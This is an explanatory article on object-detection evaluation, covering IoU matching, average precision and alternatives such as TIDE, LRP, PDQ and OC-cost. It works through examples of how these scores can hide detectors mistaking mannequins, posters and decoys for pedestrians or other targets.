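# Whether accuracy benchmarks detect AI failures caused by clutter, decoys and adversarial inputs

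## How a detector can respond to the wrong object

An object detector is a program that reports which objects of certain kinds appear in an image and where each one is. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians and cyclists, and roboticists use them for search and rescue, pest control and harvesting. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks. Each benchmark has a set of images in which people have marked the right answers, and a rule for scoring a detector's output against those answers. A detector can do well on a benchmark and still draw a box with high confidence around a mannequin, a poster or a decoy. Whether the score reveals this depends on what the detector outputs and how the scoring rule treats each part of that output.

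### From scores to reports

A detector's designers first choose a list of object classes, and everything else is background. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector for people and dogs. Trees, fences and frisbees are all background, and the detector should not report any of them. An object the detector is meant to find is called a target. For each target it finds, the detector returns a rectangle (the bounding box), a class label and a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1. Confidence ranks the boxes, but it need not equal the probability that a box is right. Boxes with a confidence of 0.9 may well be wrong more than 10% of the time.

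A detector considers far more candidate boxes than it reports. On an image of 640 by 480 pixels, RetinaNet, one of the two detectors that Miller and colleagues studied, starts with 163,206. Two filters reduce this number. One removes near-duplicates by keeping only the more confident of two boxes that have the same label and overlap heavily. The other is a confidence threshold set by an engineer. The system reports only boxes whose confidence reaches the threshold, so a box with confidence 0.62 is reported at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

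Benchmarks and products use the confidence threshold differently. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) kept every box above 0.01, because its scoring varies the threshold afterwards and needs the weak boxes too. A car cannot brake for every box above 0.01, so it has to use a higher threshold, and only the errors that remain at that threshold matter on the road.

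### Matching boxes to objects

A detector's box almost never matches the annotator's to the pixel, so benchmarks need a measure of how close the two are. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator has drawn a box 100 pixels wide and 100 high around a dog, and the detector returns a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is about 0.67. Benchmarks typically require an IoU of at least 0.5. Borji (2020) calculates in *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* that two boxes of equal size must share two thirds of their area to reach that threshold. The detector's box in this example could therefore be up to 33 pixels too far to the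 right and still meet it.

Borji also sets out the matching procedure. The scoring program sorts all detections of one class by confidence and starts at the top. For each box it finds the labelled object with the highest IoU. If that IoU reaches the required value and no earlier box has taken the object, the box is a true positive (TP). Otherwise it is a false positive (FP), either because it sits too far from any labelled object or because it duplicates an earlier match. Any labelled object that ends up without a match is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

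- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported boxes that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of labelled objects that the detector found.

A detector run on street photographs with 10 labelled pedestrians might report 12 boxes at a confidence threshold of 0.5. If eight match pedestrians, two lie on bushes and two lie on shop mannequins, precision is 0.67 and recall is 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might remove two of the correct boxes and both boxes on bushes, but leave both on mannequins. Recall would then fall to 0.6 and precision would rise to 0.75. The detector would still mistake both mannequins for people, even though higher precision is usually taken to mean that its reports are more trustworthy.

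The numbers are invented, but Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, using images they recorded from a car in 31 European cities. They raised the threshold of their best detector until its false positives fell from about six per image to 0.004, and sorted the errors by cause along the way. As the total shrank, a growing share of the false positives lay on reflections and on depictions of people, such as large posters. This share grew because the other errors disappeared faster, since a higher threshold can only remove boxes. The detector dates from 2018 and newer ones may have different rates, but the result is a reason not to rely on a higher threshold to eliminate errors on look-alikes.

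### A miss and a wrong-target detection

A wrong-target detection is a box that the detector reports as the target, at or above the threshold in use, but that lies on something else, such as a mannequin instead of a pedestrian. If the annotators left that object unlabelled, the box counts as a false positive. Many false positives are not wrong-target detections. For example, the box may be a second one on a pedestrian already found, or it may be on the right person but include too much pavement.

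When a detector misses a target, its list of detections is one entry short, and a later video frame or another sensor may still fill the gap. A wrong-target detection adds an entry with a box, a label and a high confidence, which looks like a correct detection to any system that uses the output. Miller and colleagues point out that the detector is often among the first components of a robot and that its predictions can determine what the later components do. A planner that receives only the list cannot distinguish a fibreglass figure labelled "pedestrian" at the kerb from a real person.

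The two failures can also occur together. If a detector draws its only box around a mannequin and misses the pedestrian next to it, the tally shows one false positive and one false negative. The tally would be the same if the detector had missed the pedestrian and boxed a bush in a different photograph. Miller and colleagues also count an object as a false negative if the detector boxed it in the wrong place or gave it the wrong label.

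How much missed pedestrians and false positives matter depends on the use. According to Braun and colleagues, detecting about 90% of pedestrians is enough for driver-assistance systems if false positives are close to zero, because a human is still driving. For automated driving, Feifel and colleagues prioritize avoiding missed pedestrians, but they also consider false positives highly disruptive when the bounding boxes are unrelated to any nearby pedestrian.

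### What draws the box away

The most common source of trouble is clutter, the non-target objects and texture in a scene, such as foliage, market stalls, parked bicycles and signs. Clutter is an ordinary part of a place and doesn't have to be put there deliberately. It mostly makes the target harder to pick out. The detector can also mistake a patch of texture for the target when the two happen to look alike, though no particular object causes the error.

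A distractor is a particular non-target object that competes with the target, so that the detector responds to it instead. The shop mannequin is a distractor whether or not anyone meant it to mislead. A decoy is a distractor that someone made or placed to be mistaken for the target, such as an inflatable tank in a field. The target may be in full view beside the decoy or absent from the scene. If someone moves the mannequin to the kerb to make cars brake, it becomes a decoy even though it looks the same. Tests with everyday look-alikes therefore provide some evidence about how detectors handle decoys, but probably not enough, because whoever builds a decoy can keep improving it until it works.

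An adversarial input is also made deliberately, but its maker exploits the model instead of imitating the target's appearance. The maker runs an optimisation that alters the input until the model errs. Some adversarial inputs stop the detector from drawing a box around a real target, and others make it draw a box where there is no target. The input need not look anything like the target to a person. An adversarial patch confines the pattern to one region, so someone can in principle print it and place it in a scene.

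Camouflage hides an object through colouring, pattern or shape that makes it hard for an observer to detect or recognise. Animals evolve it, and people design it for uniforms and vehicles. Some camouflage makes its wearer resemble something else, such as a leaf or a stone, but the observer isn't looking for that thing, so the direct result is a missed detection. Camouflage leads to a wrong-target detection only indirectly, for instance when a system must act on its highest-scoring box and the best one left is on another object.

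### Cases where the rules settle it

These definitions assume that people agree on what the target is, but they often disagree. *MOTChallenge* (Dendorfer, Ošep and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for tracking people through video, lists reflections and objects that closely resemble targets among the cases where even humans may not agree on one ideal answer. Benchmark organisers write rules for annotators to handle such cases, and these rules differ from one benchmark to another.

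If a detector draws a box around a person printed on the side of a bus, that box can count as correct, count as an error or have no effect on the score, depending on which of five sets of labelling rules applies. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes a benchmark that uses consumer photographs of everything from aeroplanes to sofas, and Hays's *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* reproduces the benchmark's 2011 annotation guidelines. *CityPersons* (2017) and EuroCity Persons cover street scenes, and *InsightSeg* (2026) reprints another set of rules for labelling pedestrians.

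| Rules | Printed people and reflections | A box on one counts as |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2011, in Hays | Labelled if the picture is photorealistic; people in mirrors labelled | True positive |
| *CityPersons* | Marked as a region to ignore | Nothing |
| Dendorfer and colleagues | Marked as distractors | Nothing |
| Braun and colleagues | Labelled as a separate class | False positive |
| *InsightSeg* | Not labelled | False positive, by default |

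Under the PASCAL rules, a detector that correctly ignores the man on the bus even loses recall. This makes sense for searching a photo collection but not much sense for steering a car. Braun and colleagues chose their strict policy with driving in mind, and they add that a more lenient one would be easy to apply because the posters and reflections are already labelled.

*CityPersons*, MOTChallenge and the *InsightSeg* rules treat mannequins the same way as posters. The PASCAL guidelines don't mention mannequins, but they include an instruction to label toys that look just like real cars. Under the same guidelines, an object in a mirror counts as an object, while a reflection on a window pane counts as something that blocks the view. The *InsightSeg* rules also leave out anything an annotator cannot identify as a pedestrian from the camera image, so a box on a real person whom the annotator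 could not identify counts as a false positive, just like a box on a convincing dummy.

A detector's box can straddle a target and a decoy. Suppose a person and a mannequin stand shoulder to shoulder, each filling a box 40 pixels wide and 120 high, and only the person is labelled. A detector's box of the same size, centred on the line between them, has an IoU of 2,400 / 7,200, or one third, with the person. It counts as a false positive, and the person counts as a false negative. A box 70 pixels wide that covers the whole person and three quarters of the mannequin has an IoU of 4,800 / 8,400, about 0.57, and counts as a true positive. The mannequin isn't counted in either case. To measure how far the box strayed from the person onto the mannequin, someone would have to label the mannequin too and compare the two overlaps.

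Even for a real target, the correct box depends on the dataset's labeling convention. The self-driving company Waymo draws its image boxes around only the visible parts of an object, while the annotators of EuroCity Persons estimated the full extent of a partly hidden person. If a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian, a box around the whole figure has an IoU of 1 under the EuroCity Persons convention and 0.5 under Waymo's. An IoU of exactly 0.5 counts as a match if the threshold is "at least 0.5", but not if the IoU must exceed 0.5, as in EuroCity Persons.

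Braun and colleagues measured how much a scoring rule can change a detector's result. Their main metric, the log-average miss rate, averages the share of pedestrians missed over nine levels of false positives per image. One of their pedestrian detectors scored 9.4% when they ignored its boxes on cyclists and other riders, and 11.0% when they counted those boxes as errors.

Whether a detection counts as an error can also depend on the system's purpose. *Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) evaluates a tool that warns pedestrians of building works on their path. The evaluation counts some correctly recognised construction objects as false positives because they did not obstruct the walkway.

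Some labels are simply wrong. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that 85 annotated boxes in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, contain no pedestrian, and that annotators also overlooked real pedestrians. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) shows that some posters and reflections in *CityPersons* are labelled as a distant group of people. Such errors can cause a detector's wrong box to count as a true positive and a correct one as a false positive. They can be rare. Braun and colleagues estimate that their annotators missed 0.7% of the pedestrians in the test images. But if a benchmark contains few look-alikes, even a small number of label errors can make its results on them unreliable.

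Even with clean labels and sensible rules, a benchmark can fail to reveal detections of the wrong object in three ways. First, a summary such as average precision, which condenses precision and recall into one number per class, can hide the few boxes on mannequins by pooling them with thousands of easy successes. Second, the test images may never trigger the failure. This is a risk with collections like the older Caltech 101, whose pictures Everingham and colleagues describe as largely free of clutter. Third, the benchmark may record that a box matched no labelled target but not what the box was on.

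## What average precision counts and what it hides

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) dates its use to 2007, when the PASCAL VOC challenge adopted it, and most detection benchmarks have since relied on it or a variant. AP uses confidence scores only to rank the boxes. This lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold, but it also means that some wrong boxes do not lower a detector's AP.

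### From a ranked list to one number

After matching a detector's boxes for one class to the labelled objects, the scoring program goes through the boxes from all the test images in order of confidence, highest first, and computes precision and recall after each one. This is equivalent to lowering the confidence threshold one box at a time. The resulting points form the precision-recall curve.

Suppose the test images contain four dogs and a detector returns five boxes labelled "dog", three of them correct:

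| Rank | Box | Precision so far | Recall so far | Interpolated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Precision zigzags because each false positive lowers it and each true positive raises it. Benchmarks usually smooth the curve by interpolation, using at each level of recall the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one. This makes some sense, because someone who needs half the dogs has no reason to stop at the third box, where precision is 0.67, when the fourth box raises both precision and recall to 0.75. Precision counts as zero at recall levels the detector never reaches, so the missing dog lowers the score. The AP is the area under the smoothed curve, 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.625.

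Benchmarks approximate the area in different ways. PASCAL VOC 2007 averaged the interpolated precision at eleven evenly spaced recall levels from 0 to 1, which gives 0.61 here. COCO, a large set of everyday photographs that is now the main detection benchmark, uses 101 levels and would give 0.63. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (2017) averages precision without interpolating, which gives 0.60 if there is one recall level per dog. Borji calls AP frustratingly difficult to understand and implement, and notes that a quick web search turns up conflicting explanations.

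### Averaging over classes and overlaps

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP scores for all classes. COCO also averages over IoU thresholds. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, lists COCO's defaults as 80 classes and IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The headline score averages 80,800 precision values (80 classes × 10 thresholds × 101 recall levels). AP50 is the score at an IoU threshold of 0.50 alone.

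Each class contributes one eightieth of mAP. If decoys lowered a detector's AP for people from 0.90 to 0.81 and nothing else changed, mAP would fall by about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) admit in *YOLOv3* that they and their rivals compete over differences of two or three points, so a drop of a tenth of a point would be easy to miss. Borji doubts that even a one-point difference necessarily matters in practice.

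Because mAP averages over IoU thresholds, a detector can score low solely because its boxes are imprecise. A box on a decoy well away from any target fails at all ten thresholds, while a loose box on the right object fails at only some of them. The dog box from the previous section, with an IoU of 0.67, counts as a true positive at the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and as a false positive at the other six. A detector that found every object and nothing else, but with every box this loose, would have an mAP of 0.40.

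Redmon and Farhadi's results show how large this effect can be. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, their YOLOv3 scored 57.9 and a version of RetinaNet scored 59.1. On COCO's average over ten thresholds, the scores were 33.0 and 39.1, so the gap grew from 1.2 points to 6.1. Redmon and Farhadi object that putting more emphasis on tight boxes must put less on classification, although a wrong label is much more obvious than a slightly shifted box. PASCAL's organisers had deliberately kept the IoU threshold low because the annotators' boxes were inexact. But Hall and colleagues show a box that counts as entirely correct at 0.5 although it covers only 16% of an aeroplane's pixels.

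### Ten decoys at the top of the list

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 targets of one class, and a detector reports 90 boxes, each of which matches a different target. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so AP is 0.90. If the detector also reports 1,000 boxes on clutter, all with lower confidence than the 90 correct boxes, precision over the whole list falls to about 8%, but AP stays at 0.90. This is because the extra boxes don't increase recall, and interpolated AP uses only the best precision at each recall level.

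If ten decoys at the top of the list replace the thousand boxes, the list contains *k* + 10 boxes after *k* true positives, so precision is *k* / (*k* + 10). It is 0.09 after the first target, 0.50 after the tenth and 0.90 after the ninetieth. Because precision keeps rising, the best value at or beyond any recall level the detector reaches is the final 0.90. Interpolation therefore uses a precision of 0.90 at all of those levels, and AP is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, although the detector's ten most confident outputs are all wrong. Without interpolation, AP would be the average of *k* / (*k* + 10) over the 90 targets found, with zeros for the ten missed, which is 0.67, so interpolation removes more than half of the drop in AP that the decoys would otherwise cause.

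If a detector finds *F* of *T* targets and ranks *n* false positives above all of them, its AP is (*F* / *T*) × *F* / (*F* + *n*). For a detector that finds 90 of 100 targets, one decoy at the top lowers AP from 0.90 to about 0.89, and ten lower it to 0.81. If the detector found 9,000 of 10,000 targets, ten decoys at the top would lower AP only to 0.899. Each decoy would fool the detector just as badly, but the penalty for all ten would be 0.001 instead of 0.09.

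| What the detector reports | AP | Correct among its ten most confident boxes | Precision over the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 targets | 0.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 90 targets, then 1,000 false positives | 0.90 | 10 | 8% |
| 90 targets, with one decoy at the top | 0.89 | 9 | 99% |
| 90 targets, with ten decoys after the 45th | 0.855 | 10 | 90% |
| 90 targets, with ten decoys at the top | 0.81 | 0 | 90% |
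| 81 targets | 0.81 | 10 | 100% |

The last two detectors have the same AP, so AP alone gives no reason to prefer either. But one misses 19 targets and mistakes no decoys for targets, while the other misses ten targets and gives its highest confidence scores to ten decoys.

### False boxes that leave the score unchanged

Hall and colleagues tested several such cases in the supplement to their paper. In one, an image contained a single object, and the detector boxed it perfectly with a confidence of 100%. They then added up to ten small false boxes around the border of the image, each with a confidence of 90%, and the mAP stayed at 100%. Adding exact duplicates of the correct box with the same confidence didn't lower it either, because the scoring program resolves ties by order of submission and the first box had already been matched to the object. They note that false boxes anywhere in the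 image would also have left the score unchanged, as long as the correct box came first.

In another simulation, a detector returned two identical boxes for every object in COCO's 5,000 validation images, with each duplicate directly after its original. Half of the boxes were wrong, yet mAP was slightly above 0.5. When the detector finds its third object, the list holds three correct boxes and only two duplicates, so precision at that level of recall is 0.6. The third duplicate comes too late to count there. On the first 100 images alone, the score was much higher, because a class with few objects has few steps in recall, and the duplicate left out at each step makes more difference. A larger test set reduces this distortion, but it also makes each decoy count for less unless it contains more decoys.

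The same effect shows up with real detectors. Hall and colleagues scored several on the COCO validation images, which contain 36,781 labelled objects, first with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and then with 0.05. These are the results for three of them:

| Detector | mAP (%) at 0.5 and 0.05 | Objects found | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-300 | 15.0 → 19.3 | 8,999 → 21,961 | 4,746 → 324,067 |
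| YOLOv3 | 29.7 → 30.1 | 17,390 → 23,447 | 7,728 → 50,074 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNeXt | 37.4 → 39.0 | 24,523 → 29,922 | 20,444 → 130,009 |

At the lower threshold, Faster R-CNN found 5,399 more objects but added 109,565 false boxes, about 20 for each extra object. Its mAP rose by 1.6 points even though the share of its boxes that were correct fell from 55% to 19%. The counts follow the matching rule of PDQ, the measure Hall and colleagues propose, so they differ somewhat from the false positives that enter mAP.

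The detectors are old, but the arithmetic applies to any detector. Lowering the confidence threshold only adds boxes to the bottom of the ranked list. These can extend the curve to higher recall, but interpolation prevents them from reducing any precision already credited, so AP can't fall. A researcher who wants the highest mAP therefore has reason to submit as many low-confidence boxes as the rules allow. COCO's default limit is 100 boxes per image, according to *coco evaluation* in the documentation for the detection library Detectron2. The validation images contain 7.4 labelled objects on average, which leaves room for more than 90 false boxes in a typical image.

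Borji illustrates the problem with two hypothetical detectors and two images. One detector makes no errors and the other also reports objects that aren't there, yet both have a perfect mAP. The example comes from Redmon and Farhadi, who explain that only the ranking within each class matters. A false "horse" box lowers the score only if its confidence is higher than that of a correct horse box. Suppose all the correct horse boxes have confidences of at least 0.6, all the correct dog boxes have 0.5, and the detector also reports a horse at 0.55 where there is only a bush. Both classes have a perfect AP. But a system that uses the same threshold for all classes must set it no higher than 0.5 to keep the dogs, so it also reports the bush as a horse.

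Redmon and Farhadi concede that their example exaggerates the problem, and they suggest two remedies without testing them. One is to rank the boxes of all classes in a single list, so that the false horse in their example would outrank the correct dogs and lower the score. The other is to compute AP separately for each image and average the results, which could make decoys even harder to notice. Suppose the 100 targets from the earlier example are in separate photographs, and each of the ten decoys outranks a target that the detector found in the same photograph. Those ten photographs score 0.5 each, and the average is 0.85, compared with 0.81 from the pooled list. If the decoys are instead in the ten photographs where the detector missed the target, the average stays at 0.90 because those photographs already score zero. An image with no targets has no recall to measure, a gap that the benchmark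 COCO-FP addresses.

### AP and a system with one threshold

A measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold makes detectors easier to compare, because their confidence scales vary. One detector may give its correct boxes 0.9 where another gives them 0.6, so comparing the two at a threshold of 0.7 would mostly reward the first for its scale. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe how AP avoids this by varying the threshold systematically and taking the area under the resulting curve. AP is also useful when researchers don't know where their detectors will be used, since a photo search and a car need different thresholds. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) notes that researchers commonly evaluate all the main families of detectors with mAP, so new results are easy to compare with old ones.

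AP does penalise false boxes that rank above correct ones. Hall and colleagues repeated their test with a single object but gave the correct box a confidence of 90% and the false boxes 100%. This time mAP fell as they added false boxes, much as PDQ did. By the definition of AP, one false box ranked above the only correct box halves the score, and ten reduce it to 1/11. Hall and colleagues describe as extreme the cases in which false positives do not lower mAP, and they present PDQ as a complement to mAP rather than a replacement.

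A threshold makes low-ranked false boxes harmless only if someone sets it in the right place, and AP doesn't show where that is. In the example with a thousand boxes on clutter, a threshold just below the ninetieth target would leave 90 correct boxes and no false ones. But in Hall and colleagues' image, where the false boxes have 90% confidence and the correct one has 100%, a system with a threshold of 50% would report all of them, despite the perfect AP. The same problem affects a version of LRP that evaluates each class at its best threshold. As Hall and colleagues point out, a deployed system can't choose the best threshold as it goes along.

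AP is also unaffected by any change to the confidences that preserves their order within each class. If an engineer halved every confidence, AP would be the same, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would report almost nothing. A change in lighting or camera could also shift the confidences without reordering them, and a threshold that worked during testing might then let through false boxes that it used to remove, with no change in AP.

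Decoys at the top of the list cause a different problem, because no threshold removes them without also removing every target. In the example with ten decoys, a threshold that admitted only ten boxes would admit only decoys. One that admitted 50 would report 40 targets and ten decoys, a precision of 0.80, and one that admitted all 100 would raise precision to 0.90. Making the threshold stricter to avoid false alarms would therefore make the system's reports less trustworthy. These decoys do lower AP, but an AP of 0.81 could result from either decoys or missed targets.

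The defence justifies using AP to compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it doesn't justify treating a high AP as evidence that a particular system rarely responds to the wrong object. To judge that, engineers need precision, recall and the number of false positives per image at the threshold the system will use, measured on images like the ones it will encounter. The log-average miss rate that Braun and colleagues use for pedestrians partly meets this need, since it measures misses at fixed numbers of false positives per image. But a count of false positives doesn't show how many of them are on decoys, and measures such as PDQ, LRP and TIDE differ in how far they separate one kind of error from another.

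## Measures that separate kinds of detector error

Researchers have proposed several measures that break errors down further than average precision (AP) does. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) is a toolbox that sorts a detector's errors into six types and calculates how much each type lowers AP.

### Six types of error

TIDE uses the same boxes and labels as AP. It sorts each false positive by its overlap with the labelled objects in the image, using IoU cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.1. It then corrects all the errors of one type and recomputes AP.

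| Type | Definition | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of a different class | Change the label |
| Localisation | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the reported class | Move the box onto the object |
| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of a different class | Delete the box |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of the reported class that a more confident box has already matched | Delete the box |
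| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every labelled object | Delete the box |
| Missed | An undetected object that no classification or localisation error accounts for | Remove the object from the total |

Bolya and colleagues weight each type of error by how much average precision (AP) rises when errors of that type are corrected. They prefer this to counting errors because a false box with a confidence of 0.95 usually lowers AP far more than one with a confidence of 0.05.

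In the earlier example, a detector finds 90 of 100 targets but ranks ten decoys above them, and its AP is 0.81. If the decoys stand clear of every labelled object, TIDE classes their boxes as background errors. Deleting those boxes raises AP to 0.90, so background error has a weight of 0.09. Removing the ten missed targets from the total also raises AP from 0.81 to 0.90, which gives missed error the same weight. TIDE can distinguish this detector from the one that found 81 targets and reported nothing else, which has the same AP but a background error of zero and a missed error of 0.19.

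The weights don't add up to the total loss. In the ten-decoy example they sum to 0.18, but correcting both error types raises AP by 0.19, to a perfect score, because the second correction adds 0.10 instead of 0.09, whichever type comes first. An older analysis tool for COCO corrects the types one after another, with background error near the end. When Bolya and colleagues swapped background and classification errors in that sequence for the detector Mask R-CNN, the apparent share of background error shrank drastically. TIDE avoids this order dependence by measuring each correction from the original AP.

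Because the weights are differences in AP, they share some of its weaknesses. Deleting the thousand low-confidence boxes on clutter from the earlier example would leave AP at 0.90, so TIDE gives them a weight of zero. The weights also depend on the IoU threshold. For Mask R-CNN on COCO, background error has a weight of 4.1 points at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 7.0 for missed objects and 6.2 for localisation. At a threshold of 0.9, localisation error rises to 55.1 points and background error falls to 0.3, although the boxes on the background are the same. AP is only 12.0 at that threshold, so the background boxes can't reduce it much further.

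TIDE can also mislabel the error when a box partly covers a decoy. If a box straddles a person and a mannequin and has an IoU of one third with the person, TIDE labels it a localisation error and corrects it by moving it onto the person. Miller and colleagues traced errors through the internal stages of detectors and found that most of the errors TIDE labels as localisation errors came from the part of the detector that assigns classes.

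### Background error in better detectors

In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied TIDE to Mask R-CNN, RTMDet and YOLOv9, which score 40.1, 52.8 and 55.6 mAP on COCO. Other types of error shrank as the detectors improved, but background error stayed high. Liu and colleagues conclude that progress against false positives on clutter has been limited even as mAP scores have risen.

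This is probably right, but a constant weight does not necessarily mean a constant number of errors. The same false boxes lower a better detector's AP slightly more, because it has more recall over which to lose precision. Ten decoys at the top of the list lower AP by 0.083 for a detector that finds 50 of 100 targets and by 0.09 for one that finds 90.

Missing labels are a bigger problem, because TIDE counts a box as a background error when the detector finds a real object that the annotators overlooked. A better detector may find more of these objects. Bolya and colleagues inspected Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO and attributed 50 of them to bad annotations. They also found that background error dominated on PASCAL VOC but almost disappeared on Cityscapes and LVIS, which have much denser labels.

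Recent work confirms that many labels are missing. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) reports that COCO's 5,000 validation images have about 37,000 labels, while two re-annotated versions have 41,000 and 47,000. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that corrected labels reduced the rate of overlooked objects by 50% in a sample from PASCAL VOC and by 72% in one from KITTI. Some of the detections that Liu and colleagues counted as background errors may therefore be correct. Their dataset, COCO-FP, avoids this problem by adding images that contain no COCO objects.

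Researchers continue to build on TIDE's categories. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025) uses them to study why detectors do worse on some sea animals than on others, and notes that mAP is still the most common metric. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) uses TIDE's rules to assign every box to a type, then estimates the probability that a given box is wrong.

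Theodoridis and colleagues extend TIDE to compare two detectors object by object. Their method lists which labelled objects both detectors found, which only one found and which neither found. When they compared two versions of Mask R-CNN on COCO, the version with the lower mAP still found objects that the other missed. They leave most false positives to future work, because comparing those would require matching the two detectors' boxes directly, and there is no well-defined way to do so. Labelled decoys would help, since wrong boxes from both detectors could be matched to the same decoy.

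Feifel and colleagues divide false positives in pedestrian detection into three kinds. A scale error is a box centred on a pedestrian but the wrong size, a localisation error is a box close to a pedestrian, and a ghost detection is any other false positive. A box on a lone mannequin is therefore a ghost detection, while a box on a mannequin next to a pedestrian can be a localisation error. This distinction makes sense for a car, which has to brake for the pedestrian anyway, but it would be less useful for a robot that has to pick out one person to follow.

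### Counting errors at a fixed threshold

The simplest alternative to AP is the number of false positives per image. An engineer sets a confidence threshold, counts the false positives above it and divides by the number of images. This shows how often a system raises false alarms, and it works on images without targets. *A Smart Classroom Behavior Analysis Framework* (2026) adds a separate count for false positives caused by neighbouring people or by the edges where one person hides another, which gives its developers more information about crowded rooms than a single total would.

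A per-image average can hide large differences between images. Adeniji, Obasi and colleagues trained two detectors to find malaria parasites in photographs of blood smears (*Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, 2026). One averaged 3.80 false positives per image, but the variance was almost eight times the mean. If false positives were spread at random, the variance would about equal the mean. A clinic with badly prepared slides could therefore see far more false alarms than the average.

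Localization Recall Precision (LRP) error combines false positives with missed objects and loose boxes. Oksuz and colleagues define it at a confidence threshold and an IoU threshold *τ* as

LRP = [Σ (1 − IoU) / (1 − *τ*) + FP + FN] / (TP + FP + FN),

where the sum runs over the true positives. Each false positive or missed object costs 1, and each correct box costs between 0 and 1 depending on how loose it is. The dog box from earlier, with an IoU of 0.67, costs 0.67 at *τ* = 0.5. Lower scores are better, and the three components can be reported separately.

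In one example by Oksuz and colleagues, a detector that finds half the objects without any false positives has an AP of 0.5, and so does one that finds them all but adds a near-duplicate of each. LRP's components show which detector missed objects and which added extra boxes. Optimal LRP is the lowest LRP error a detector reaches for each class across all confidence thresholds. For one version of the detector Faster R-CNN, the best thresholds ranged from 0.18 to 0.93 across COCO's 80 classes, so a single threshold would suit some classes badly.

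Probability-based Detection Quality (PDQ) also measures how well a detector expresses its uncertainty. Hall and colleagues developed it for robots that combine information from several sensors. A detector reports a probability for every class and for the position of the box's corners. PDQ then scores each pair of a detection and an object on two qualities:

- Label quality is the probability that the detector gave to the object's true class.
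- Spatial quality falls when the detector gives a low probability to pixels on the object or a high probability to pixels outside the object's box.

PDQ scores each pair of a detection and a ground-truth object by the geometric mean of its spatial quality and label quality. It chooses the pairing with the highest total quality in each image, adds up the qualities over all images and divides by the total number of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Each false positive therefore adds one to the denominator, regardless of its confidence. This is why PDQ fell from 11.9% to 4.4% when Hall and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold of their Faster R-CNN with ResNeXt from 0.5 to 0.05, even though mAP rose.

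A low PDQ isn't necessarily caused by false positives, however. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv3 had a label quality of 95.8% but a spatial quality of only 6.2%, because ordinary detectors report the edges of their boxes as if their positions were certain. If a box lies mostly on a mannequin but overlaps a person even slightly, PDQ may also pair it with the person and count it as a true positive of very low quality.

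The table compares these measures on three detectors from the earlier examples. It assumes that each of 100 images contains one target and that every correct box has near-perfect quality.

| What the detector reports | AP | TIDE background error | Optimal LRP (lower is better) | PDQ | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 targets, then 1,000 boxes on clutter | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 10 |
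| 90 targets, with ten decoys at the top | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| 81 targets | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 |

PDQ and false positives per image include every box the detector reports, so boxes on clutter dominate both. Optimal LRP excludes those boxes by raising the threshold. The detector that ranks ten decoys first scores slightly better on LRP and PDQ than the one that misses 19 targets. Neither score would change if the decoys ranked lower but stayed above the threshold.

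### The cost of correcting an image

Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Correction Cost for Object Detection Evaluation*, propose a measure of how much someone would have to change a detector's output to make it match the labels. Their optimal correction cost (OC-cost) scores each image separately. The cost of matching a box to a labelled object is

*c* = *λ* × (1 − GIoU) / 2 + (1 − *λ*) × (1 ∓ *p*) / 2,

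where *p* is the confidence, with a minus sign if the class is right and a plus sign if it is wrong. GIoU is a version of IoU that equals 1 for identical boxes and becomes negative as separate boxes move apart. The weight *λ* sets the balance between location and class. Leaving a box or an object unmatched costs a fixed amount *β*. The program finds the cheapest set of matches, averages the costs within each image and then averages over the images.

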